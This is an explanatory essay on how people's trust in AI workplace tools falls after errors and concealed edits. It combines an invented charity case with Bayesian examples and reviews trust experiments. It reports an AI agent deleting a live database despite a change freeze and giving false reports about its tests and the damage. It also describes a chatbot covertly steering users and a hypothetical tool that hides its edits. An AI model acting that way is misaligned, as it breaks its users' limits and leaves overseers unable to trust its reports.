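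Trust recovers much more slowly than it falls. A clean record is only weak evidence that a tool is ordinary, because 80% of a faulty tool's records are clean too. Ten clean checks in a row would reduce the probability that the tool is faulty from 68% to 19%, and it would take 17 to get back to 5%. Ruth could therefore be slow to trust the tool again without being unforgiving or misunderstanding the numbers.

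The result depends heavily on what Ruth believed at the start. If she had given the faulty tool a 1% chance instead of 5%, the discovery would raise that chance to 29% and the expected edit rate to about 6%. If the worst tool she considered possible edited only 2% of records, the expected rate would stay below 1% even after the discovery. The result depends most on whether a seriously faulty tool is a real possibility, which is hard to rule out because the models differed so widely in the tests by Laban and colleagues.

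### When a check is worth its cost

Knowing that 13.7% of records may contain an edit, Ruth still has to decide whether to check them. A simple rule is to check a record when the probability of an edit, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of checking. If acting on an edited record costs the charity £200 on average and a check takes £5 of staff time, checking is worthwhile when the probability is above 5/200, or 2.5%.

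Before the discovery, the expected loss from an unchecked record was about £3, so Ruth was right not to spend £5 on a check. Afterwards the expected loss is about £27, so she should check. After 14 clean checks, the probability falls back below the 2.5% threshold and she can stop. The rule leaves out what she learns from a check about the tool in general, which is a reason to sample a few records even below the threshold.

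The threshold also depends on how much an error in the record would cost. If an error in the tea rota would cost £20, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 25%, so Ruth can leave the rota unchecked even now. For a contractor's booking worth £2,000, the threshold is 0.25%, so she should have been checking all along.

Abandoning the tool is a separate decision. Suppose it saves the charity £12 per record compared with taking minutes by hand. If nobody checks the records, the expected loss of £27 is more than the saving. If someone checks every record for £5, the charity is still £7 better off per record than without the tool. On these figures, the discovery justifies checking the tool's work but not yet giving it up.

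These figures hold only if checks find every edit. If a check catches only half of them, the threshold doubles to 5%. Missed edits would then cost about £14 per record on top of the £5 check, and the tool would no longer be worth its £12. Owen may catch fewer than half, because alone he can only reread a plausible page. He might do better to ask someone who was at the meeting, or to stop using the minutes for decisions he can't reverse.

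### Is a steep fall in trust irrational?

A manager might still tell Ruth that she is making too much of one sentence. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. The tool had a long record of success.
2. The edit is one more result to set against that record.
3. One result should barely change an estimate that rests on many.
4. Ruth's use of the tool should change no more than her estimate of its reliability.

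Conclusion: a large drop in trust or use after one edit is irrational.

The tool's past records are evidence that it was reliable only if someone checked them. If the charity had compared all 50 with recordings and found 49 intact, Ruth's score should be 0.96 and the manager would have a strong case. But the charity checked only five, so nobody knows whether most of the records were intact.

If Ruth is confident that the tool is ordinary, she can reasonably count the edit as one more result. If the tool might be faulty, the edit is also evidence about whether it is, and the Bayes calculation shows how much difference that can make. If someone had hidden the edit, she would also have questions about honesty, which an error rate doesn't measure.

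The third premise is correct as a piece of arithmetic, but it has little force when the estimate rests on five checks.

An employee's use of a tool can reasonably change more than her estimate of how likely an edit is, because checking becomes worthwhile only above a certain probability. If a rise from 2.4% to 2.6% crossed that threshold, Ruth would have good reason to start checking. Even a much larger rise would give her no reason to check the tea rota, where an edit would do little harm.

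The manager's better objection is that Ruth didn't pick the record at random. She happened to reread a passage about herself, and other edits come to light because somebody complains. One edit found in either way among 50 records is weaker evidence than one edit found in a single random check. How much weaker depends on what share of edits would come to light without anyone looking. The table uses the same two invented tools and the same starting probability of 5%. In each row, one edit has come to light among 50 records and nobody has checked the rest.

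| Share of edits that come to light | Chance that the tool is faulty | Expected edit rate | Worth checking at a 2.5% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 12.9% | Yes |
| 10% | 44% | 9.2% | Yes |
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.8% | No |
| 100% | Below 0.01% | 0.5% | No |

A faulty tool would edit about ten of the 50 records. If people discovered half of all edits, Ruth would expect to have heard of about five, so hearing of only one is reassuring. If they discovered only 2%, a faulty tool would usually have caused no complaints, and she could conclude very little from the lack of complaints about the other 49 records. The manager's objection is right where people usually notice silent edits. It is probably wrong for most minutes and case notes, where the altered text reads well and the original is often gone, but nobody seems to have measured what share of edits people discover.

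Ruth noticed a change to an objection, and the tool may alter objections more often than attendance lists or dates. If so, 13.7% could be too low for contested decisions and too high for everything else. She would then do better to concentrate her checks on records of disagreement.

None of these figures would give Ruth good reason to reject everything the tool writes. Even at an edit rate of 13.7%, about six records in seven would be unaltered, and an altered record may still describe the boiler correctly.

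## How people change their use of a tool after seeing it err

The calculations for Ruth's 50 records estimated how much she should change her trust in the minutes tool. Experiments measure how much people's trust and use do change. In most of them, participants work with an automated aid, see it make errors, and then rate it, choose whether to keep using it, or bet money on it. The researchers control the number of errors and make sure participants see them, which doesn't happen in an ordinary workplace.

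### Knowing why an aid errs

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies with students at Cameron University. An automated aid advised the students as they judged whether each slide of terrain at Fort Sill, a US army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. At first the students considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. This explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

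That last result should worry an employer who hopes to keep employees' trust by explaining errors. Suppose the vendor tells Ruth that the minutes tool confuses speakers who talk over each other. If that is the main cause of its errors, she can check those passages and rely on the rest. If the tool also rewrites old pages, the same explanation could reassure her about records she ought to check. An employer who measured only how many people kept using the tool would count both cases as successes.

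### Giving up a better forecaster

The best-known evidence for algorithm aversion comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They used real application data to forecast how well past business students had done, as a percentile of the class. The researchers also built a statistical model that made forecasts from the same data. The study had three steps:

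1. The researchers assigned participants at random to see 15 of the model's forecasts, make 15 of their own, do both, or do neither. After each forecast, participants saw the student's true percentile.
2. Participants chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.
3. After the ten forecasts, they rated the model and themselves.

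| What participants saw first | Confidence in the model (1–5) | Confidence in themselves (1–5) | Expected share of the model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | Expected share of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% | 32% |

Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it, even though its forecasts would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves.

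The same thing happened in other versions of the study. Two of these, with 410 and 1,036 online participants, asked people to rank US states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which people made nearly twice as much error as the model. In another, 354 people chose between the model and a different participant, so the effect doesn't depend on people favouring their own work. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. As a group, those who saw both sets were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

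Part of the fall in confidence corrected an overestimate. The bonuses imply that the model's forecasts were within 5 percentiles about 18% of the time, so the people who expected 28% were closer than those who expected 47%. In the airline task, people who hadn't seen any forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right.

Participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own expected the model to be slightly more accurate, yet most of them made the costly mistake of betting on themselves. Ruth could make a similar mistake if she gave up the AI minutes for a colleague's handwritten notes. The altered sentence shows that the tool is worse than she thought, but to choose between them she would also need to know how often the notes are wrong.

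The choice was also cruder than most decisions at work, because participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

### Trust after each success and failure

Dietvorst and colleagues measured confidence once, near the end. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) tracked it from one result to the next. In the study, 75 adults looked at 150 pictures and then took a memory test with 40 trials. In each trial, they saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. An automated aid recommended one of the two, and they could change their answer. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending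 on the group.

| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One wrong recommendation lowered trust by about as much as three right ones raised it. Participants still trusted good aids after the last trial, when trust averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. A tool that errs occasionally can therefore keep most of its users' trust if they also see it succeed.

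How far trust fell after an error depended partly on whether the error changed the participant's answer. Trust fell by 5.0 points when a wrong recommendation led participants to change a right answer, and by 3.7 points when they kept their answer, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Another possible explanation is that participants, who chose when to follow the aid, did so when they already trusted it more and their trust had further to fall.

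If outcome bias is the explanation, Owen's trust could fall further than that of a colleague who noticed the altered sentence before acting on it. Both would have the same evidence about the tool, but Owen would also have to cancel a contractors' booking because he acted on the sentence.

### Five confident errors

The aid in the memory test only recommended a picture. Many AI systems also indicate how sure they are, with a score or through their wording. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested how users' trust changes when those signals are badly wrong.

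Participants in the study judged 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers, and the system's confidence score was the main guide. Participants said whether they thought each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the answer was right. Normally the system was right 70% of the time and gave higher scores to its right answers. For one group, however, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and had confidence scores of at least 70%.

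That group then bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw no such errors. They judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%, and earned about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Their bets stayed low even though the system had gone back to normal after answer 15.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Estimated change in bets afterwards | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
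|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5 cents (not significant) | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

After one error, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that a single mistake destroys trust. Five errors in a row had a lasting effect. Late in the session, people who had seen them had relearned how to read the scores and could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group, but still bet 1.5 cents less.

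The bets measure trust only indirectly, because participants bet on their own judgement of each answer. A low bet could mean that they doubted the system or their ability to interpret its scores. Either doubt has a similar effect in an office, because an employee who can't tell which lines of the minutes are accurate will hesitate over all of them.

Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. In a version that mixed trivia with mathematics, the researchers placed the confident errors in only one type of question. Bets on that type fell by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other by 0.53 cents. If people treat records the same way, discovering an altered objection would also make Ruth somewhat warier of the line about the boiler.

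### Bidding to use a tool

The tools in these experiments made forecasts or gave short answers, whereas a minutes tool produces a whole document. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied a slightly closer case, a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They asked how the number of errors affects use, and whether people mind more when AI fails at something a person would find easy.

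In the first phase, 577 US adults each saw the tool's attempts at ten diagrams. For each one, they looked at a sketch and an instruction to the tool, guessed whether the tool would get the diagram right, and then saw the result. The researchers had arranged for one, three or five of the ten to be wrong, and for the errors to fall on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. At the end of the phase, participants saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

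In the second phase, participants could pay to use the tool themselves. For each new diagram, they wrote an instruction and stood to win 50 cents if the tool drew it correctly. The price worked as follows:

1. The participant enters a bid, which is the most she would pay for the attempt.
2. The computer draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than her bid, she pays the price (not her bid) and the tool attempts the diagram.
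4. If the price is higher, she pays nothing and has no chance of the reward.

This procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, gives people a reason to bid what they think the attempt is worth. Suppose a participant thinks she has a 60% chance of success, which makes the attempt worth 30 cents to her on average. Her best bid is 30 cents, because if she bid 40 she might have to pay 35, and if she bid 20 she could miss the chance to buy the attempt for 25. The bid therefore measures reliance through behaviour, since she can lose money by misstating her willingness to use the tool.

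The table compares the average bids with two calculations. The third column gives the chance of success at which the average bid would be best. The last column gives the best bid for someone who expected the same success rate as in the first phase.

| Errors seen | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid | Best bid at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | 54% | $0.45 |
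| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | 48% | $0.35 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | 42% | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, but the effect was small. The success rate fell by 40 percentage points between the first row and the last, while the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Someone who applied the observed rates directly would have lowered their bid by 20 cents. The statistical evidence is stronger for the first step (p = 0.009) than for the second (p = 0.028). Both tests are one-sided, meaning they look for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would put the second p-value just above the usual 5% threshold.

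The low bids in the first row don't prove that people overreacted to one error. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, and some may have doubted that they could do it well or disliked the risk of losing money. Every group also saw at least one error, so the experiment shows how further errors affect people who already know the tool is imperfect, not how much the first error reduces people's willingness to use a tool. Ruth already knew her tool was imperfect only if she had found earlier mistakes in the minutes.

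Participants did not bid significantly less after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones (an average of $0.23 versus $0.25, p = 0.16). Errors on easy diagrams did make them slightly more pessimistic about how useful AI would be to them, but this hardly affected their bids. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI reacted more strongly. After five errors on easy diagrams, they bid about 9 cents less than people who followed AI daily or weekly. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may care more about whether errors are predictable than whether they occur on tasks people find difficult. If so, a minute-taking tool that errs only when recording objections would keep more of its users than one that errs at random, provided users can see the pattern.

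### Do people judge algorithms more harshly than each other?

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans who make the same mistake. Later work has made this less certain.

Some evidence contradicts the idea that people generally dislike algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. The earlier research they review is mixed. People relied on friends rather than software for recommendations of books, films and jokes, but in some work on logic problems they favoured a computer's argument, and still did so after seeing errors. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports three experiments with 841 people on financial and romantic decisions, also notes that researchers now dispute whether people avoid algorithms by default. Most of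 these findings are compatible with the narrower claim that seeing errors puts people off.

One explanation for the narrower claim is that people think an algorithm will keep making the same mistake. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. Participants in the forecasting studies also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich and colleagues think the assumption is often wrong, and propose telling people when an algorithm can learn. An employer should say this about a workplace tool only if it's true. If the minutes tool doesn't use Ruth's corrections, she is right to expect the same error again.

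Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, offer a different explanation, that people are reacting to blatant mistakes, which even those with limited expertise confidently recognise. In two of their four experiments, one with a predictive model and one with a large language model, blatant mistakes put people off more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. Participants also avoided another person who made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. Another experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there too.

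This need not conflict with the diagram experiment, where errors on easy tasks brought no extra penalty, because the two studies tested different things. Anthis and colleagues varied how hard the diagram was to draw, and participants learned of every failure, while Müller-Trede and colleagues varied how easily people could recognise the mistake. A tool can fail at an easy task in a way that is hard to notice, as when a fluent sentence in the minutes names the wrong person.

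If obvious mistakes drive people away from a tool, how much they use it is a poor guide to how much damage it does. The error in the altered sentence was obvious to Ruth, but Owen couldn't see it. In the document-editing tests by Laban and colleagues, the stronger models did less damage overall, but the damage was harder to see. Employees might therefore keep using such a tool more than its records justify, and then react sharply to the one error that somebody recognises.

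### Employees and their AI tools

Most participants in the studies so far were students or paid volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. An experiment with working adults found that the size of the error mattered. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) describes research by Smith, Amo and Gonzalez, who gave more than 300 people workplace scenarios in which they relied on AI for decisions. Participants read either that the AI was highly competent or a neutral description of it, and then learned that it had made no errors, minor errors or major errors. They tended to forgive minor errors, especially if they had read that the AI was competent. After a major error, trust fell sharply whichever description they had read.

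Imagining a mistake at work is different from dealing with one. It also isn't obvious whether a silent edit would count as a minor mistake. The change to Ruth's minutes is one sentence long, but it reverses her position and has already led to a booking, so two employees could disagree about whether it was minor.

Evidence from daily use is scarcer. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), Qin, Liu and colleagues spent a week at a power grid company's call centre and interviewed 13 staff. The centre's AI assistant transcribes calls live, drafts summaries, fills in forms and labels callers' emotions. Staff know that it makes mistakes, such as splitting phone numbers, confusing words that sound alike and transcribing strong accents poorly. One employee said that it might transcribe only the first 10 or 15 minutes of a call lasting more than half an hour.

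They responded differently to each of its functions:

- Staff use the transcript despite its faults. One employee scrolls back through it for addresses and said he couldn't do without it. When his headset failed during a call, he read the customer's words on the screen and carried on.
- They edit the draft summaries heavily, and a team leader said that typing one from scratch could be quicker.
- They check the address and the power supply unit that the assistant enters, because a mistake there can affect who receives the job. The same team leader said that there would be many errors if they accepted the default suggestions.
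- Most ignore the emotion labels. The assistant seems to judge emotion by volume, and staff can hear for themselves whether a caller is angry.

This looks more like targeted wariness than algorithm aversion. The call-centre staff kept using the transcript despite their low opinion of the emotion labels, whereas distrust in the betting experiment spread from one type of question to another. The staff had the advantage of using the assistant every day, seeing the same kinds of error repeatedly, and having heard the call themselves. Participants in the betting experiment had a few minutes and no independent way to check an answer.

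Qin and colleagues interviewed employees but had no computer logs, so they could report what employees said they check, but not how often they check it or how many errors they miss. The study also covers only one site, and some of the researchers work for a power grid company themselves, which may have made staff more careful about what they said.

The study also did not include people who use the finished records without having heard the calls. Like Owen, an engineer who receives a job with the wrong address depends on someone else having checked it. The assistant sometimes revises its draft during a call or after it ends, and staff can deal with this because they edit the text before filing it. If it revised a form after they had filed it, their check would miss the change.

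### How finding a silent edit differs

In the forecasting, memory, betting and diagram experiments, participants learned promptly whether each result was right, so they could form a fair estimate of the error rate. Ruth knows of one failure and has dozens of unchecked records that she can no longer count as successes. The experiments don't include that uncertainty, so they may understate how far her trust would fall. The closest result is probably the lasting effect of five confident errors, which gave participants reason to doubt a signal they had been using to judge everything else.

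The participants also had little personal connection to the output. They forecast how well strangers had done at business school or watched a tool draw somebody else's diagram, whereas the minutes record an agreement that Ruth never gave. Personal involvement may matter, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves, though this compares two separate studies. Someone whose own words have been changed might react more strongly, but these experiments don't test that.

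Participants in the laboratory could easily switch away from the tool. In the forecasting studies they could drop the model by choosing another option on the screen, and in the diagram experiment they could bid nothing. Ruth has no other set of minutes to use, so if her trust fell, it might show only in ways that page views don't measure, such as keeping her own notes.

It is also hard to say how long the effect would last. The betting sessions averaged less than seven minutes, and the memory experiment took about half an hour. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken feelings of trust or mistrust. An older experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), which Yang and colleagues describe, lasted three days. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, and their trust rose gradually while a pump worked and dropped sharply at each of two faults. Three days is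 still short compared with reading the same team's minutes every week. The call-centre staff had settled into a routine of checking some fields and ignoring others, but nobody measured how they worked before they noticed the first errors or how long the routine took to form.

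## Why concealment may damage trust more than a mistake, and what repairs it

The machines in those experiments made their errors openly, but a tool can also give a false account of what it did. Suppose Ruth asks the minutes tool what it changed in May, and it lists the finished task but leaves out the sentence it altered. The omission doesn't add to the harm the altered sentence has done the charity, but Ruth will probably trust the tool less than if it had reported the change. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, gives an everyday example. Someone might lend another DVD to a friend who forgot to return a rented one, but hesitate if the friend had claimed to have sent it back while it was still sitting on his television.

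A competence violation is a breach of trust that people put down to lack of ability. An integrity violation is one they put down to dishonesty or disregard for accepted rules. The argument that concealment is worse than a mistake goes roughly like this:

1. Employees treat a concealed edit as an integrity violation, even if the edit itself was an accident.
2. One dishonest act tells people more about someone's character than one mistake tells them about someone's ability.

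Conclusion: a concealed edit costs more trust than the same edit openly admitted, and the lost trust is harder to win back.

### Why one lie can outweigh one mistake

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) trace the difference to what people assume about skill and honesty. Most people think a skilled accountant can still make mistakes, so they don't take one faulty tax return as proof that she lacks skill. They also think an honest accountant won't cheat even when cheating would pay, so they see one deliberate fraud as proof that she is dishonest. One excellent return is strong evidence of skill, but one honest return is weak evidence of honesty, because dishonest people also behave honestly when they have no reason to cheat.

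Bayes' rule shows how large the difference could be. In this invented example, Ruth initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the person taking the minutes is careless and a 5% chance that he is dishonest.

- A careful minute-taker misreports somebody at one meeting in 20, and a careless one at one meeting in five. After one mistake, Ruth's suspicion of carelessness rises from 5% to 17%.
- An honest minute-taker falsely denies a change once in 1,000 times, and a dishonest one once in ten. After one false denial, her suspicion of dishonesty rises from 5% to 84%.

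This result depends on the assumption that honest people almost never give false denials. If they gave one 1 time in 50, perhaps because they forgot what they had changed, a single false denial would raise Ruth's suspicion to only 21%.

### The accountant who denied her mistake

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas on business students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter said the candidate's previous employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she didn't know the tax rules, and others heard that she had done it on purpose.

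In a pilot with 71 students, both accusations did a lot of damage before the candidate replied. Students' willingness to hire her, on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.28 to 3.26 after the accusation of ignorance and from 4.84 to 2.00 after the accusation of intent. But a more general measure, their willingness to take a risk by relying on her, fell by 1.48 points in both cases. The pilot wasn't designed to test whether dishonesty immediately damages trust more, and it only partly supports that idea.

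The candidate's reply had a clearer effect. In the first main experiment, 200 students saw her respond to an accusation in one of two ways. She either apologised, accepted responsibility and promised that it wouldn't happen again, or she denied everything and blamed office politics. There was no proof either way. When she was accused of acting out of ignorance, students rated her integrity higher after an apology (5.32) than after a denial (4.27), but when she was accused of acting intentionally, they rated it much lower after an apology (2.73) than after a denial (4.39). An apology both confirms guilt and signals an intention to improve. Kim and colleagues argue that people give more weight to the intention to improve when the fault is lack of skill, and more to the guilt when the fault is dishonesty.

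A second experiment, with 444 students, is closer to a concealed edit because the students later learned the truth. After the video, they read an official ruling that the candidate was innocent or guilty. The table shows the average ratings when the ruling was guilty.

| What she had done | Her reply in the interview | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed a wrong return through ignorance | Apology | 4.60 | 4.21 |
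| Filed a wrong return through ignorance | Denial | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Filed a wrong return on purpose | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Filed a wrong return on purpose | Denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |

When the candidate falsely denied a mistake, she received the same integrity rating as if she had committed fraud, which supports the premise that concealment can turn a competence violation into an integrity violation. The students were almost as willing to hire a candidate who admitted fraud as one who admitted ignorance, but a false denial lowered their willingness to hire her by more than a point in either case.

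Other measures changed much less. The students would have given her about the same responsibility in all four cases. They were also judging a stranger in a role play, and her tax return had not harmed them. Ruth, by contrast, has worked with the minutes for months and has a contractors' booking to undo.

The same experiments suggest that people can benefit from concealing wrongdoing. Denying fraud worked well while nobody could prove it, and once it was proved, people who had denied it were rated no lower on integrity than people who had confessed. Kim and colleagues warn that this rewards false denials and suggest that managers create stronger incentives for honesty. A manager who has deleted earlier versions of Ruth's minutes might deny it for the same reason, especially if he believes that no other copy exists.

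### Trust after a lie in a money game

The hiring experiments measured trust at one moment. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, followed it over seven rounds of a game with 262 participants, most of them aged 19 to 22. Each round worked as follows:

1. The participant receives $6 and either keeps money or passes the $6 to an anonymous partner.
2. Any money passed triples to $18, and the partner decides how much to return.
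3. The participant learns what the partner returned, or would have returned.

The researchers had scripted the partner's choices so that he returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the others. About half the participants also received false messages before the first two rounds, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Before round 3, some participants received a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither.

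The table shows each message's estimated effect, in percentage points, on the chance that a participant would pass the money. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated these effects with a statistical model fitted to participants' choices, and the third row combines two of their estimates.

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier deception, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
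| Promise without earlier deception | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Promise after deception | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| Apology without earlier deception | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |

In round 3, after two rounds of getting nothing back, people who had received false messages were as likely to pass the money as people who had received none. When the partner began to behave well, those who hadn't been lied to regained their trust, and the others lagged behind. Like the pilot with the accountant, this suggests that concealment may damage trust mainly during recovery. An employer who measured trust the day after a discovery could therefore conclude that the concealment hadn't mattered much.

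A promise made trust recover much faster, but only for people whose partner hadn't already lied. Its effect also faded, because by round 6 the partner's conduct alone had restored nearly as much trust. The apology had no significant effect in any of these rounds, but it was a weak apology. The partner admitted that he had "screwed up" and had tried to take too much, but he didn't mention or explain the false messages or offer any money back.

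Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, which is a strong claim to make from a seven-round game. Their estimate of a 37-point long-run gap is fairly uncertain and comes from extending the model beyond the rounds people played. The false messages also made participants about 35 points more likely to pass their money in round 2, so more of the deceived participants lost it. Some of the later gap may reflect that loss rather than the lie.

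The game made trust easier to recover than it would be at work in one respect, because participants saw the partner's fair offers even in rounds when they had kept their own money. Ruth won't see later accurate pages if she stops using the minutes after a false reply, and even if she keeps reading, she can't tell which pages are accurate.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with an AI tool that conceals edits. The closest recent study is about advice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 US adults talk with a chatbot about a topic such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards a harmful aim, such as making riskier financial decisions, without revealing that aim.

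An interface called DISARM alerted 238 of the participants to the chatbot's manipulation. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that it could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could open a reply to see the phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without DISARM.

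Labels revealing the chatbot's hidden aim made it less persuasive. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants without the labels moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those with them. The labels also lowered the average rating of the chatbot's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51. They lowered ratings of how ethical it was by 0.85 standard deviations and ratings of how capable it was by 0.52. Learning of the hidden aim thus hurt the chatbot's perceived character more than its perceived skill, as expected from the argument about integrity.

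Participants' behaviour changed less than their opinion of the chatbot. Their intention to act on its advice fell by 0.52 standard deviations. In about 40% of their messages, including those sent before the first notice, they carried on the conversation without pushing back. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

At the end, Smith and colleagues told both groups the hidden aim, so everyone had the same information. The participants who had seen the labels still rated the advice lower on all five measures, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. The researchers didn't ask about good intentions again, and they collected the second ratings minutes after the first, so nobody knows whether the loss of good faith would last until the following week.

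The study also can't show that deception damages trust more than a mistake does, because no group saw the chatbot make equally harmful honest errors. The interface labelled the replies as manipulative, so people didn't have to work that out themselves. Ruth would have to decide for herself what a false list of changes meant, which may be hard. When two of the researchers independently labelled the tactics in 100 of the chatbot's replies, they agreed only moderately. The labels in the experiment came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which an ordinary employee would never see.

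### Can a tool without intentions betray anyone?

A sceptic could accept all of these findings and still think Ruth misunderstands software if she feels that the tool lied to her. Betrayal requires an intention, and on this view a minutes tool has none. The false sentence and the false list of changes would both be output errors, and every concealed edit by a tool would be a competence violation.

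The objection is weak as a prediction about employees, because participants in the chatbot study readily rated software lower on ethics and good intentions. But that shows only how people respond, and they could all be making the same mistake.

A false report matters even if nothing intended it. For Mayer and colleagues, integrity includes a match between words and actions, and Ruth can check whether the tool's reports match its edits without assuming anything about its motives. If the tool edited badly but listed every change accurately, she could supervise it by reading the list. Suppose reading the list for a page costs 50p of her time, and checking the page against a recording costs £5. Once she knows the list can omit changes, she needs the £5 check, so using a record safely costs ten times as much. She therefore has good reason to trust the tool less after a false list than after the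 same edit with an accurate one.

A false denial counts heavily against a person because honest people seldom give one. But the sceptic is right that if ordinary AI tools often misdescribe their own work, one false list doesn't show that this tool is unusually bad. The list is still a reason not to rely on the tool's own account to check its work.

The people behind the tool do have intentions. The best-known case involves Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software for customers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with the agent and posting about his progress on X. He reported that it had deleted his live database, invented data and given him false reports. When he questioned it, the agent produced a "confession" that many news stories repeated. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded publicly. Lemkin's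 and Masad's posts support some parts of the story much better than others.

| Claim | Who or what made it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from a live database | Lemkin and Masad | The customer and the vendor agree |
| It did so after Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes | Lemkin | His posts and screenshots |
| It invented data and gave false reports about tests | Lemkin | His posts and screenshots |
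| The deletion was impossible to reverse | The agent's output | Wrong, since Lemkin later reported restoring the data |
| The agent had "panicked" | The agent's output | Nothing beyond the output itself |

The "confession" is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. When asked to explain an action, a language model generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, and Lemkin's questions already accused it. An answer about panic fits that conversation whether or not anything like panic affected the earlier commands. The agent's false statement about recovery also shows that its account of the incident was unreliable. Lemkin had good reason to think the reports were false, but the transcript can't establish that the agent meant to deceive him.

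Masad treated the deletion as the company's responsibility. He called it unacceptable, offered a refund and announced technical changes, including separating the development databases from the live ones. That seems right, because people had decided what the agent could access. A company can also properly be accused of dishonesty. If the vendor of Ruth's minutes tool knew that the list of changes was incomplete and still advertised it as a full record, the vendor misled her, whether or not software can be dishonest. If the vendor didn't know, it was at most careless.

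One customer's posts can't show how much trust employees usually lose after such an incident, or whether they blame the tool, the vendor or their own manager.

### What apologies, explanations, denials and promises can do

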